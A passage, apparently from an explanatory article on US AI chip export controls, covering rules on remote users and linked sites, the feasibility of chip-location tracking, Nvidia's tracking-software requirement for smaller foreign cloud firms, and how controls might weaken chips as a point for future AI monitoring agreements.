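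Some of the tools would carry over. The January rule makes applicants list remote users in China and seven other countries, and the November rule counts chips across linked sites. Location checks are also becoming more practical. In March, the US chip industry's trade association called the proposed tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia staff had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. On November 30, Nvidia announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, Faisal reports.

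Restricting a rival's access to chips can also weaken chips as a control point. Chips are easiest to oversee while so few companies make them. If the controls help China build a second supply chain, a later agreement to monitor AI would also require inspectors in Chinese fabs and the Chinese government's consent to admit them.
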